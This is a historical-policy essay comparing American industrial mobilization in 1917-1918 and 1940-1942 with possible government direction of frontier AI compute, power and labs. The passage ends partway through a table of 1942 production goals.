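# Lessons from interwar industrial mobilization planning for state direction of advanced AI

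## How America organized industry for war, and what frontier AI depends on

Industrial mobilization means turning a country's civilian industry to war production under some degree of government direction. The United States did this twice, in 1917 and 1918, when the Army had trouble getting guns to France, and again from 1940 to 1945. Between the wars, officers in the War Department, which ran the Army, wrote plans for doing it better the next time. When the second mobilization began, President Franklin Roosevelt set most of those plans aside, and a series of new agencies, ending with the War Production Board (WPB), worked out the controls as they went along. People who expect the federal government to take a larger role in advanced artificial intelligence, which a few private companies now lead, have begun to look back to this history.

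### Artillery in 1917 and 1918

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the Army had no stockpile of equipment, no plan for creating one, and no clear idea of how much it would need. Schubert (1994) writes in *Mobilization*, an official Army history, that a plan would not have helped much, because officials knew so little about where the country's factories were or what they could make.

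Before the war, military and civilian opinion agreed that a large emergency would require an army of half a million men, and the 900 field guns on hand were enough for that. The first wartime program called for 42 divisions. Ayres (1919) calculated in *The War with Germany* that these would need 2,100 light field guns almost at once, or about 3,200 counting reserves and guns in transit. Keeping the army supplied afterwards would take only about 100 new guns a month, but equipping it within a reasonable time would take capacity for 300 or 400 a month. A country that starts a war with empty depots therefore needs three or four times as much factory capacity at the start as it will need later.

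*Restoring the Primacy of Army Mobilization Planning* (Devine, 2025) quotes the historian Arthur Herman's claim that the War Department ordered 10,000 75 mm guns and only 143 ever reached the front, a figure that has come to stand for the whole episode. The underlying numbers, in the wartime director of munitions' official report, *America's Munitions 1917-1918* (Crowell, 1919), are slightly different. Crowell's contract table adds up to 10,622 barrels, and 143 is the number of complete American-built guns that left for France before the armistice of November 1918, whether or not they reached the front. Ayres counted 3,499 artillery pieces of all sizes that the Army received in France. American factories made 477 of them, and troops used 130 of those in battle, so at most 130 American-built 75s saw action.

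The main obstacle to building the French pattern of gun, which made up more than half the order, was its recuperator, a mechanism that absorbs the kick of each shot and returns the barrel to its place so that the crew need not aim again. Nobody outside France had ever made one of these. American plants had finished about 1,400 barrels and 1,221 carriages by the armistice. French manufacturers relied on their mechanics to remember many exact measurements, and complete drawings of the 75's recuperator arrived only in February 1918, ten months after the United States entered the war. The next month the Singer company, which made sewing machines, agreed to build 2,500 recuperators and put up a factory in New Jersey to make them. By the armistice, government inspectors had accepted only one, from the Army's own arsenal at Rock Island. No French-pattern 75 from an American factory reached the army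 in France. The 143 guns were American and British designs that engineers had adapted to fire French shells.

Machine tools were scarce throughout the war. To equip another recuperator plant, in Detroit, government agents seized trainloads of machinery on the docks awaiting shipment to Russia, and sent divers to recover a metal planer that had fallen overboard. Cancian, Saxton and colleagues (2020), in *Industrial Mobilization*, put the usual interval between a first order for artillery and quantity production at 12 to 18 months, which is most of the 19 months America spent in the war.

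But some of the shortfall was deliberate. In June 1917 the Army decided to keep its own guns for training and to equip its first divisions in France with French and British pieces, sending steel and copper in return. Late that year the Allies offered to arm every American division that arrived in 1918, and asked American industry to concentrate on explosives, propellant and heavy shells, which would ease the strain on shipping. France delivered 1,828 of its 75mm guns before the armistice, and Ayres reported that the divisions ready for the front always had enough light guns. In defending his own record, Crowell relied heavily on this agreement and on the argument that the real target was the campaigns of 1919 and 1920. His defense is fair up to a point, but Ayres, who also wrote for the War Department, conceded that American plants turned out complete guns more slowly than the planners had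 intended.

### The War Industries Board

Procurement was as disorganized as production. The Army bought through independent supply bureaus, which bid against one another and the Navy for the same goods, raw materials and factory space. Prices rose, and freight jammed the railroads until the war effort was nearly paralyzed.

President Woodrow Wilson's administration set up the War Industries Board on July 28, 1917, instead of the British-style ministry of munitions that some politicians wanted. The board was part of the Council of National Defense, a committee of six cabinet secretaries, and was the third body to attempt the job since March, according to the administrative history in the National Archives' *Records of the War Industries Board*. Newton Baker, the secretary of war, had opposed creating the board and sided with his own bureaus against it. The first chairman broke down under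 the strain. The second soon resigned because he believed the board lacked authority, according to EBSCO's reference article on the board.

In March 1918 Wilson made Bernard Baruch, a financier, chairman of the War Industries Board and gave the position more power. His letter of appointment, *Woodrow Wilson to Bernard M. Baruch* (1918), gave the chairman alone the final decision on everything except prices, with the other members as advisers. The board was to find or create new sources of supply, convert existing plants, buy for the Allies, and decide who got scarce goods first. Wilson also told Baruch to leave alone whatever was already working. In May the board became an independent agency.

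The board's main instrument was the priority, a ruling on which orders a supplier must fill first. The Army's bureaus now had to settle their disputes among themselves before they approached the board, and an Army priorities officer under General George Goethals enforced this rule. The board then weighed the Army's requests against everyone else's. Other agencies tended to follow its rulings. The Fuel Administration, for example, shipped coal in the order the board set. This gave priorities their force, because a manufacturer who refused to cooperate could lose the materials he needed for the rest of his business.

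Benjamin Beede, in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, calls Baruch's reputation as an economic dictator a legend. Baruch had to bargain with large industries such as steel and motor vehicles, and the armed forces kept setting many of their own priorities. Schubert gives the board more credit for central control, though he adds that it never had good data on requirements or resources. The accounts are compatible, but the short period limits what either can prove. Baruch had eight months before the armistice, less time than it took to bring a new gun into quantity production, so the artillery figures are weak evidence of how well his system worked. Wilson abolished the board at the end of 1918, and it had no part in returning industry to peacetime work.

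### The agencies from 1920 to 1945

In the National Defense Act of 1920, Congress gave the War Department the standing duty of planning for the next industrial mobilization. The dates below come from Schubert, Devine, the National Archives' *Records of the War Production Board* and HyperWar's *The War Agencies of the Executive Branch of the Federal Government*.

| Date | Law or body | Role |
|---|---|---|
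| June 4, 1920 | National Defense Act | Put the assistant secretary of war in charge of Army procurement and industrial planning |
| June 1922 | Army and Navy Munitions Board | Brought the two services' supply planning together |
| 1924 | Army Industrial College | Trained officers in industrial mobilization |
| August 9 to November 24, 1939 | War Resources Board | Civilian group that advised the Munitions Board |
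| May 29, 1940 | National Defense Advisory Commission | Advisers on production, materials, labor, prices and other fields |
| January 7, 1941 | Office of Production Management | Took over the commission's production, materials and labor divisions |
| August 28, 1941 | Supply Priorities and Allocations Board | Coordinated the supply and allocation of defense materials |
| January 16, 1942 | War Production Board | Directed war procurement and production |
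| May 27, 1943 | Office of War Mobilization | Coordinated the war agencies from above |
| October 3, 1944 | Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion | Inherited that role and added the return to civilian production |
| November 3, 1945 | Civilian Production Administration | Succeeded the WPB, which closed on this date |

The War Department also published an Industrial Mobilization Plan for running the wartime economy, with editions in 1930, 1933, 1936 and 1939.

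### What a frontier lab uses and makes

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. As of December 2026, the leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. Chinese developers are months behind.

A model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. To train the model, the lab starts with random weights, runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the program, and uses an automatic procedure to adjust the weights a little each time so that the output improves. Training a leading model occupies many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model for customers takes the same sort of chips for as long as the model is in use. The industry calls this processing capacity "compute"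 and measures it in chips or chip time.

AI chips are useless without buildings and power, though they look like the scarcest input because few companies can design them and fewer can manufacture them. Benson Pham, a student of political science, collects some figures in the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*. An AI processor draws 700 to 1,200 watts, against 150 to 200 for the central processor of an ordinary server. A rack of AI servers draws 70 to 80 kilowatts, against 8 to 15 for a rack in a traditional data center. The largest campuses need power on the scale of a gigawatt, about the output of a big nuclear reactor, and in some places a new data center can wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Pham also cites OpenAI's projection that it would spend $115 billion between 2024 and 2029, and an estimate that AI data centers worldwide will need $5.2 trillion by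 2030. He takes these numbers second-hand, in an essay that argues for a large federal program, and forecasts in this field age quickly, but the figures are good enough to show the scale.

The slowest component limits how fast AI capacity can be built, as it did with the 75 mm gun. A warehouse of chips cannot train a model without a grid connection, just as a gun barrel could not be used without a recuperator.

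The remaining input is the researchers and engineers who know how to plan a training run and rescue one that is going wrong. They are few and in high demand, and much of what they know is not written down. Those who waited for the French drawings in 1917 faced a similar problem.

All this yields two products. The first is the model's weights, which fit in a file. They may cost a fortune to make, but copying them costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the people who trained it. Some developers publish their weights so that others can do this. The leading American labs keep the weights of their best models secret and sell the second product, a service. Customers send requests over the internet to a model running in a data center, which sends back answers. They never hold the model, and the lab can change it, limit it or switch it off at any time.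 By contrast, an army owned a gun outright once it was delivered, and the factory had no further control over how the army fired it.

### Why the comparison is being made now

The federal government has also used wartime language. In November 2025 it launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to build an AI platform for science from the national laboratories' data and computers, and the executive order compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Pham thinks the program is too narrow because it leaves out the private labs and the coordination of power and finance, and he proposes a national consortium modeled partly on the WPB. Others call for nationalization, and the Pentagon is in court with Anthropic after a dispute over military use of the company's models. Much of this reflects worry about China and a suspicion that a few companies now hold something a state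 may need urgently. Interest in the older history has also revived for other reasons. Devine wants the Army to return to mobilization planning because a long war with China or Russia would soon exhaust its present forces.

The analogy has one weakness that affects almost everything a government might try. Munitions had, in effect, one buyer, while AI has a very large civilian market. The bureaus, the Navy and the Allies competed for guns and shells, but they all belonged to governments on the same side, and much of the War Industries Board's work was getting them to act as a single customer. AI labs sell much the same models to programmers, schools, hospitals and banks as to public agencies. In 1918 an official could tell a gun's recuperator from a sewing machine and give the recuperator priority. In a data center, military and civilian work may run on the same chips and the same weights,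 and when compute is short, whatever the government claims for itself reduces the service that paying customers use and that helps finance the next model.

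## The Industrial Mobilization Plans of 1930 to 1939

Congress had put the assistant secretary of war, a civilian, in charge of planning because it thought that buying on such a scale required business experience. But Hacker (2025), in *Arsenal of Democracy*, a study of what the Second World War mobilization can teach defense planners today, notes that the assistant secretary could bring in other departments only by persuasion.

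### Who did the planning

The Planning Branch, a small group of officers in the assistant secretary's office, did most of the work. They took over the files of the War Industries Board and sought out Baruch's former staff, the engineering societies, the railroads and the steelmakers. In October 1937 the branch had 18 officers. *The Army Industrial College and Mobilization Planning Between the Wars* (Johnson, 1993) reports that the War Department justified even that many to its inspector general on the grounds that the Army expected to spend more than $8 billion in the first year of a war.

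Bringing in the Navy took longer. The Army and Navy Munitions Board, which consisted of the two departments' assistant secretaries and some committees, deadlocked in 1924 over how to state each service's needs. The Army was working from a general mobilization plan, and the Navy from one of the "color plans," each written for a war with a particular country. The Navy also had less reason to care about industrial mobilization, because warships take years to build and the fleet stayed closer to readiness in peacetime. In 1932 the two departments reorganized the board and put it in charge of the industrial plan. *Mobilizing Civilian America*, a 1940 Council on Foreign Relations study by Tobin and Bidwell, counted 30 officers on the board's staff, all with other duties.

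The War Department opened the Army Industrial College in February 1924 to train people for this work. No other country had a school like it. Students worked through set problems, such as how Britain, France and Germany had controlled their industries in the First World War, and later tested the Army's own plans in war games. In a three-day game in 1933, the students ran the emergency agencies while the faculty played the president and the peacetime departments. About 1,000 officers had graduated by December 1941, when the college closed for part of the war. They included 17 of the 18 officers who served in the Planning Branch in 1937.

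According to Hacker, the Army also hoped that officers with industrial training would keep businessmen from running the next mobilization as they had run the War Industries Board. This motive fits poorly with the published plans, which all put civilians in charge.

The college never had much prestige. Hugh Johnson, a retired general who had represented the Army on the War Industries Board, called it a "get-rich-quick course" in 1938 and said that most of its instructors "never even ran a peanut stand." In 1940 White House aides told Roosevelt that many of the Army's plans were student exercises, but the archives do not support this. Johnson's study concludes that the Planning Branch and the Munitions Board wrote the plans, and that the college tested them and trained the people who wrote them. Students did draft some of the later annexes, with mixed results. In December 1940 an instructor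 advised against replacing the existing annex on power and fuel with his class's version.

### The four editions

The Army's plans of 1922 and 1924 were sketchy. They dealt with buying weapons and hardly touched the wider economy. The first fairly complete Industrial Mobilization Plan, from 1930, was largely the work of Major Dwight Eisenhower. He described it as a study containing a tentative plan, written as a narrative so that outsiders could learn from it. The public first saw the plan in May 1931, when General Douglas MacArthur, the Army's chief of staff, presented it to a federal commission.

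Under this plan the president would appoint a Director of War Industry as his personal representative. Military officers would help add up what the services needed. A civilian, advised by a few prominent industrialists, would find the capacity to make it. Purchasing officers would skip competitive bidding and send their orders to factories that had agreed in advance to work for the Army or the Navy. Where materials ran short, the director's staff would rank the orders.

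Price control would begin early in the war with basic raw materials. Officials would negotiate with the sellers, allow them "a reasonable profit based on costs," and extend the controls gradually rather than freeze all prices at once. The planners took great care not to antagonize businessmen, though they hinted that the government might have to seize goods or plants from those who refused to cooperate.

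Three revisions followed. The first added detail, and the next two cut it back.

| Edition | Length | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 102 pages | Kept the scheme of 1930 in more detail, with appendices on conscription and on propaganda and censorship |
| 1936 | 75 pages | Left out conscription and propaganda as "being revised"; gave labor more seats on the bodies that would settle disputes; accepted a draft of managers |
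| 1939 | 18 pages | Put a War Resources Administration at the center; moved the detail into separate annexes; relied mainly on public opinion to hold down prices |

Earlier editions also contained draft laws, so that Congress could act quickly when war came.

The Army and Navy Munitions Joint Board's *Mobilization of industry. Industrial mobilization plan, revision of 1939* (1939) put one administrator, who answered to the president, in charge of factories, raw materials, power and fuel, and transportation. The president could add agencies for finance, foreign trade, labor, prices, publicity and conscription as needed. "Patriotic business leaders" would fill the senior posts in the War Resources Administration. The new agencies would close when the war ended, and existing departments would keep to their ordinary work, because the planners feared that any permanent agency they enlarged would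 be hard to shrink.

On labor and prices the text had become vague. It called for a "voluntary distribution" of workers without explaining how to get them into munitions plants or keep them there. It said nobody should profiteer but offered no means of preventing it. Tobin and Bidwell give two reasons for the missing detail. The planners had dropped some subjects because they caused trouble in Congress. They had also come to distrust detailed blueprints, since war might arrive in a boom or a depression, and a financial plan for one would be useless in the other. The annexes, which the planners could revise one at a time, were a sensible answer to the uncertainty about economic conditions but did nothing about the trouble in Congress.

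Every edition before 1939 depended on M-Day, the single day on which mobilization would begin. The planners assumed that war would have broken out or be imminent, that Congress would grant sweeping powers, and that the new agencies, the draft and the factories would all start at roughly the same time. Critics have called this the plans' great error ever since. Hacker partly defends it, because a production schedule has to count from some date and the Army wanted rifles to be ready when the recruits arrived. The 1939 edition allowed a more gradual start, but mobilization was already starting gradually by then.

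### Factories, materials and educational orders

A much larger body of work supported the published plans. The planners first listed about 1,200 items that the Army would have trouble getting because they were complex, slow to make, or needed in huge numbers. Nearly half were weapons, ammunition or other ordnance. By the end of 1937 the supply branches had written more than 700 detailed plans for these items, with drawings, inspection procedures, and estimates of the machine tools, labor and materials a manufacturer would need.

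Officers in regional procurement districts then surveyed factories and matched them to the items. If a company agreed, the Army recorded an "allocation," a legally non-binding agreement that the plant would make a set quantity of an item by a set date in an emergency. By 1926 the Army had more than 20,000 allocations, and its surveys eventually covered most of the country's important industrial plants. The Navy kept its own list of 18,000 possible bidders for the 40,000 items it expected to need. The two services' claims conflicted in 1935, when the Army began allocating the output of 12,000 important plants to itself, and the Munitions Board had to resolve the conflicts. *Fortune* magazine suspected in 1940 that many company vice presidents had filed their M-Day assignments and forgotten them.

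The planners kept two lists of raw materials. "Strategic" materials, such as manganese and rubber, were essential, and the country could not supply its own needs. "Critical" materials, such as vanadium, posed a less serious problem. The planners wanted stockpiles, but Congress objected to the cost and domestic producers resisted. In 1939, Congress finally authorized $100 million for stockpiling over four years.

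Congress was equally slow to fund educational orders, the planners' most original device. An educational order was a contract, awarded without competitive bidding, for a firm to produce a small quantity of a weapon or part it had never made. The firm learned to meet military standards and kept the special tools so that it could restart production quickly in wartime. Procurement officials estimated that the Army got goods and equipment worth about 85 percent of what it paid, and that the other 15 percent went to training the workforce. For items that did not justify a trial order, the Army commissioned "production studies," which worked out on paper how a plant would convert and where bottlenecks would occur.

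Congress refused to fund this work at least four times in the 1920s and 1930s. It approved the first educational orders in 1938 and authorized $34.5 million for them in 1939, when it also voted more than $1.5 billion for ordinary military and naval expenses. Almost 300 companies received some benefit before large-scale production began. Far more firms had only an allocation, which cost the Army little but from which they learned nothing about making the weapon.

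### Congress, labor and the War Resources Board

The commission MacArthur addressed in 1931 grew out of anger about war profits. Soldiers in the First World War had earned $30 a month, sometimes working beside civilians who made $10 or more a day. The American Legion, the main veterans' organization, spent the 1920s demanding that the government conscript industry as well as men. In June 1930 Congress responded by creating the War Policies Commission, a panel of cabinet secretaries, senators and representatives. Organized labor insisted that the commission not consider drafting workers.

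About 60 witnesses appeared, including Baruch and peace groups that opposed any mobilization plan because, they said, it would encourage people to think about war. All but one of the commissioners approved the Army's scheme. They also recommended giving the president wartime power over prices and taxing 95 percent of any income above a person's or company's average for the previous three years. Congress did not pass the legislation.

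The next inquiry was much less friendly to the plan. Senator Gerald Nye's committee began investigating the munitions industry in 1934, the year the bestseller *Merchants of Death* appeared, and later examined the 1933 edition of the plan. The commission had mostly asked whether the plan would work, but Nye's committee also wanted to know who would bear the burden. It feared that employers and officials would use the draft to push strikers into the army, and that the proposed publicity agency would censor the press. It objected that the president alone would decide when the emergency was over, which could allow him to set up a military dictatorship, and it found the limits on profits worthless. The committee's own bill would have paid for war out of taxes and drafted managers instead of workers and soldiers. The Senate Finance Committee cut the tax rates, arguing that the original rates would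 destroy industry's incentive to produce or encourage evasion, and the bill never came to a vote.

The planners never obtained a law. They responded to criticism partly by making concessions, such as the extra seats for labor in 1936, and partly by deleting the provisions that critics objected to. The deletions made the plan easier to defend but less useful, because a wartime government would still have to recruit workers and limit profits.

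By 1937 the new assistant secretary of war, Louis Johnson, wanted a standing board of prominent civilians to review the plan. Roosevelt asked whether the Council of National Defense, set up in 1916, still existed in law and could do the same job. Johnson argued against reviving it, and in August 1939 he got his War Resources Board. Edward Stettinius of U.S. Steel chaired it, and the other members came from AT&T, General Motors, Sears, Lehman Brothers, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Brookings Institution. According to the announcement, in an emergency the board would become the War Resources Administration, with powers like those of the old War Industries Board.

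This was a political blunder. Nobody on the board represented labor, and the American Federation of Labor passed a resolution of regret. Harold Ickes, the secretary of the interior, called the board "a potential nucleus for an extra-legal autocracy" that would destroy the New Deal, Roosevelt's program of economic and social reform. In late September, less than two months after the board's appointment, Roosevelt told reporters that it had finished its work and would soon disband.

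The board delivered its report in November. According to Hacker, the board recommended carrying out the plan but criticized the proposed organization and thought industry had contributed too little. The White House did not publish the report. An officer recalled in 1945 that there had been about 50 copies and that the president's had disappeared. When the House Military Affairs Committee asked for the report in June 1940, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, refused, saying that the Munitions Board had already studied and applied the report's recommendations.

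### Why Roosevelt set the plan aside

In the spring of 1940, as German armies overran Western Europe, prominent people in both parties urged Roosevelt to use the plan. Instead, in May he revived the 1916 council's advisory commission, which required no new law and had no chairman. In July Donald Nelson, who coordinated defense purchases and later headed the WPB, told the commissioners that their program seemed to have abolished the M-Day plan, and asked them to find out which parts they could still use. They appointed a committee to report by July 24. Johnson found no mention of a report in the minutes.

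The Bureau of the Budget, part of the president's executive office, explained the decision in a 1946 history. The plan presumed a state of war, in which Congress would grant almost any power it was asked for, but in 1940 the country was at peace. The plan also called for a single administrator with more power than Baruch had ever held. Appointing one would have been close to abdication by the president when decisions about factories were also decisions about whether to arm Britain. The bureau also thought the plan could give the military more influence over the government than was desirable or politically wise.

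This account comes from Roosevelt's side, but the text of the plan supports it. The 1939 edition centered the war economy on one man, and the planners had assumed an emergency in which the president's authority was secure. But Roosevelt was about to run for a third term, and much of the public associated M-Day with dictatorship. Hacker adds that Roosevelt did not want to lose New Deal gains such as limits on working hours. The drafters had partly foreseen the problem, since Army writers admitted in the 1930s that much would depend on the president's personality and the mood of Congress. But they never prepared a version for a president who wanted to keep control himself.

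By then the plan also no longer fit the circumstances. One naval officer said after the war that he and his colleagues had all been depending on M-Day, but "M-Day did not come." Instead, the country mobilized gradually and the administration set up its own controls, which it would have had to scrap to adopt the plan when Pearl Harbor was attacked.

### What the planners foresaw and what they misjudged

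The plans were better on how to run a war economy than on how the country would move to one. The table draws mainly on Hacker and Devine.

| What the planners expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| The services would do the buying, and civilians would manage industry, materials and labor | This division of work lasted throughout the war |
| Scarce materials would need central control | The WPB used priority ratings and then, when these proved too weak, fixed allotments |
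| Prices would need some form of control | The wartime scheme drew directly on the plans |
| New, temporary agencies would do the work | Roosevelt created a series of them, with less power at first than the planners wanted |
| Mobilization would begin on one day, with full legal powers | It began in stages after 1938, and the powers came piecemeal |
| The Army would fight a defensive war | It fought large offensives overseas |
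| Mobilization would take about 18 months | Munitions output peaked in 1943 and 1944 |
| Foreign orders would not matter much | In 1938 British and French orders for American aircraft were five times those of the United States |
| Most civilian production could stop | War production depended on much of it |
| The emergency would suspend ordinary politics | An election, isolationists and labor disputes all shaped what the government could do |

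The mobilization planners prepared to defend the hemisphere for political reasons. The color plans imagined offensives abroad, but a public plan to equip an expeditionary army would have caused an uproar. Altman (2014), in *U.S. Army Interwar Planning*, makes the same point about the Protective Mobilization Plan, the companion scheme for raising troops. He argues that critics have judged it unfairly, because the planners only ever meant it to protect the United States and its outlying bases. That clears the officers of incompetence, but the factories still had to equip a different army from the one in the plan.

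The accuracy of the 18-month estimate depends on the starting point. Hacker dates the end of general ammunition shortages to about mid-1943, roughly 18 months after Pearl Harbor. But industry had been expanding for more than 18 months before Pearl Harbor, helped at the start by British and French orders, so the whole process took about three years. An estimate that counted only from Pearl Harbor would have misled anyone who had to decide how long the existing Army must hold out.

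The planners also misjudged quantities because they had little evidence except consumption in the previous war. In the 1920s and 1930s they tended to assume that production would rise to meet whatever the strategists required.

### Whether the plans shortened mobilization

All this work arguably failed. Roosevelt never created the War Resources Administration, and the Army's supply branches never put their factory allocations into effect, despite years spent negotiating them. The plans had no workable labor policy and no link to an actual war strategy.

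Hacker argues that the planning shortened mobilization anyway. Over 90 percent of wartime ordnance contracts went to firms that officers had surveyed between the wars. Army officials later estimated that production studies had saved at least three months. Winchester, the gunmaker, thought an educational order had saved it a year in expanding production of the M1 rifle. When Roosevelt began creating agencies in 1940, the draft laws helped Congress quickly give those agencies powers, and the Army's priority lists showed where to spend the first large appropriations. Louis Johnson wrote that year that the program would have been "virtually impossible" without two decades of study.

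This evidence varies in strength. The 90 percent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the surveys covered most of the country's important plants and the Army could hardly have placed its orders elsewhere. Louis Johnson was defending his own department, as were the officials who estimated the three months. Winchester's claim is more convincing because it concerns one product and one factory, although it is still a company's guess about what would have happened otherwise. Some wartime controls resembled those in the plans, but the plans drew on the experience of 1918, which Roosevelt's officials could have consulted directly.

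Even so, Hacker is probably right about the lower-level work. In 1917 the supply bureaus did not know where the country's factories were or what they could make. By 1940 they did, and nearly 300 firms had received some help in learning to make an unfamiliar product. This knowledge was useful whoever was in charge and whenever mobilization began, whereas the scheme for the top of the government depended on a kind of president and a kind of crisis that the planners did not get.

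The planners also promoted the plan poorly. Donald Armstrong, an officer who had worked on it, said in 1945 that they had shown it to a few experts such as Baruch but had failed to win the confidence of industry and, above all, labor.

### What a plan for AI would contain

A peacetime plan for AI on this model would start with a list of the tasks the government wants AI to do in an emergency and how much computing each would take. Defending power grids against hackers, sifting intelligence, designing weapons and training a new model all make different demands on a data center. Officials would then need to know who has which chips, where they are, how much electricity each site has, and which sites could handle secret work. The Army could use its survey of a machine shop for years, but the equipment in data centers changes so quickly that companies would have to report to the government regularly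 to keep a survey useful.

In a plan for AI, the list of strategic materials would become a list of chips, memory and electrical equipment, noting which come from abroad and how long they take to replace. Some of these are poorly suited to stockpiling. An AI chip loses much of its value within a few years in a warehouse, unlike manganese, which keeps indefinitely.

Educational orders would work well for AI. An agency could pay a lab to install a model in a government data center, run it there with no outside connection, and train cleared staff to operate it. Another contract could pay for moving a model from one manufacturer's chips to another's. These exercises would show who needs to be involved, which licenses and security rules obstruct the work, and how much of it depends on a few engineers. They would cost little compared with a data center, but the history suggests they would be hard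 to fund before a crisis, because a successful exercise produces little that a legislator can see.

Much of the rest of the plan would consist of standard contracts, draft laws with end dates, and an understanding with allies about who may use American capacity. The plan should also have several levels of response instead of a single M-Day, because an AI emergency might build up over months of cyberattacks or a tightening supply of chips, without any moment at which Congress would grant broad powers. The labs, their employees and their large customers should see a draft early, or they may react to it as unions did to the 1933 plan.

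It is unclear whether any US body has such a plan as of December 2026. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended one element of such a plan: agreements to give the Defense Department priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. Hacker writes that the US military has not seriously considered industrial mobilization since the end of the Cold War, and Devine writes that it is missing from the Army's current reform priorities. This neglect makes a detailed plan for AI unlikely, but a secret or unfinished one could exist. The War Department had been planning for about ten years before the public saw any of its work in 1931.

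## Estimating what will be needed

A mobilization plan that lists every factory in the country is still of little use if nobody knows how much to order. A requirement is the quantity of a good or material that a program needs by a given date. Hacker calls setting requirements both the first step and the main challenge of mobilization planning. American officials set requirements repeatedly between 1940 and 1942, and by early 1942 their totals far exceeded what the country could make.

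### The arithmetic of a requirement

Planners start from the size of the force. They multiply the number of military units by the equipment each one carries, add replacements for expected losses and a reserve for items in transit or under repair, and subtract what is already in the depots. They then convert the weapons needed into tons of material using a bill of materials, which lists how much of each material one item requires. Finally, they count back from the delivery date.

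The example below uses invented round numbers. The Army wants to equip ten armored divisions and keep them in action for six months, and all the tanks are due in 16 months.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Initial equipment | 10 divisions × 250 tanks | 2,500 tanks |
| Losses | 8 percent of 2,500 each month, for 6 months | 1,200 tanks |
| Reserve | 20 percent of initial equipment | 500 tanks |
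| Stock on hand | | minus 200 tanks |
| Tanks to build | | 4,000 tanks |
| Steel | 4,000 × 40 tons | 160,000 tons |
| Monthly rate | 16 months, less 6 to equip the plant | 400 tanks and 16,000 tons of steel a month |

If the loss rate turns out to be 16 percent, the Army needs another 1,200 tanks and 48,000 tons of steel, and the loss rate is the number planners know least about before a war. The steel figure is also easy to get wrong, because it has to include metal scrapped during manufacturing. In November 1942, a WPB committee discussed a report on 22 types of aircraft engine (Civilian Production Administration, *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board*, 1946). On average, 73 percent of the steel used to make them was wasted, so an engine containing one ton of steel required almost four tons.

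When William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, took charge of production on Roosevelt's advisory commission in 1940, he asked the services "how many pieces" they wanted. They could tell him how many men they hoped to equip, but they had not calculated how much equipment those men would need, and manufacturers had to know that before they could buy machine tools. Public statements continued to use the number of men. That summer, Time reported, Knudsen told the press that industry could "equip completely a modern army of 2,000,000 men."

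### From defending the hemisphere to winning overseas

The interwar plans had assumed a defensive war, and the first wartime goals did not come from a strategy for winning a war overseas. In May 1940 Roosevelt called for 50,000 military planes, about as many as American factories had built since the Wright brothers' first flight. Twelve days later, according to the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the Army's chief of staff approved an operating force of 2,726 combat planes. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Roosevelt's also had to cover trainers, replacements and the Navy. But his was a political target, and nobody had calculated it from the squadrons needed and the losses expected.

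In July 1941 Roosevelt asked the secretaries of war and the navy what it would take to defeat the country's potential enemies. Major Albert Wedemeyer, of the Army's War Plans Division, drafted the Army's part of the answer. He started from the enemy's strength and the campaigns needed to overcome it, and arrived at an Army of about 8.8 million men with some 215 divisions. Defense Media Network's *A Matter of Priorities* recounts that the head of his division, Brigadier General Leonard Gerow, warned that outproducing Germany would not be enough to beat it. Gerow thought production should follow from a strategy and the forces needed to carry it out. The services' combined estimate became the Victory Program.

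Stacy May, the government's chief statistician for defense production, worked with British officials to compile the Anglo-American Consolidated Statement. It put American, British and Canadian stocks of weapons, current output and planned output into one set of tables. Officials could then compare the three countries' expected supply with their future needs.

Historians disagree about which document mattered. In *An Unknown Future and a Doubtful Present* (1990), an official Army study of Wedemeyer's work, Charles Kirkpatrick treats Wedemeyer's plan as a blueprint for the wartime Army and the mobilization that equipped it. The military historian Jim Lacey argues in *Keep From All Thoughtful Men* (2011) that the people who ran the mobilization made little use of the plan, and that May's statement was the basis of the production program.

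The committee's minutes support Lacey on production. In February 1942 its chairman told the members that the president's munitions goals had come from a consolidated balance sheet of American, British and Canadian inventories and production, which had led to a target of spending $140 billion to $150 billion by September 1943. He also described a December 1941 estimate for an army of 3.6 million men. That is far below Wedemeyer's figure, but the estimate covered only 1942, so it does not rule out a much larger army later.

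The Army's peak strength supports Kirkpatrick, since it reached about 8.3 million men in 1945, close to Wedemeyer's number. But it had only about 90 divisions, so Wedemeyer got the total nearly right while misjudging what most of the men would be doing. The name "Victory Program" has added to the confusion, because civilian officials also used it for the munitions program that grew out of May's figures. May's statement probably did more to decide what factories made, while Wedemeyer's plan probably did more to prepare the Army for its eventual size.

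### The feasibility dispute of 1942

After Pearl Harbor the goals rose quickly. Roosevelt asked for 60,000 planes in 1942 and 125,000 in 1943, and the services raised their other requirements to match. In the WPB's first months, its chairman, Donald Nelson, agreed to let the Army and Navy place orders without the board's prior approval. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) suggests he may have had little choice, since the board had no staff able to review so many contracts. Each service therefore set its own requirements, and nobody with authority over all the services checked the total.

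Nelson had also set up a three-member Planning Committee to anticipate problems about six months ahead. Its chairman was Robert Nathan, a 33-year-old economist whom Time's *Nelson's Brain Boys* described as "an all-out expansionist even in the early days of defense," which made him an unlikely person to argue for smaller goals. Simon Kuznets, who had done much to develop the measurement of national income, headed his research section.

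The committee considered a program feasible if the economy could meet all the stated requirements at once in the time allowed. The Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of Lacey's book, describes Kuznets's four-part method in some detail. He estimated the national product and subtracted essential civilian consumption and investment to find the upper limit for the war. He then compared the program with supplies of raw materials, with factories and machine tools, and with labor. When he had to make assumptions about output, he generally chose ones that left more room for military production.

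His report of March 1942 found that the program failed several of these tests. Rubber, nickel and explosives would run short that year, and copper, zinc and other materials in 1943. For some machine tools, industry would need more than two years to supply the number required in 1942 alone. The program also needed more workers than the country was likely to have. Edelstein, in *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001), emphasizes the national-product and labor-force analysis, which gave civilians a way to question the military's total without judging each weapon.

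The table shows how the totals changed, using the committee's figures. The figures are in billions of dollars and cover munitions and war construction but not soldiers' pay or food.

| Date in 1942 | Stated goal for 1942 | Stated goal for 1943 | Economists' estimate of what was feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
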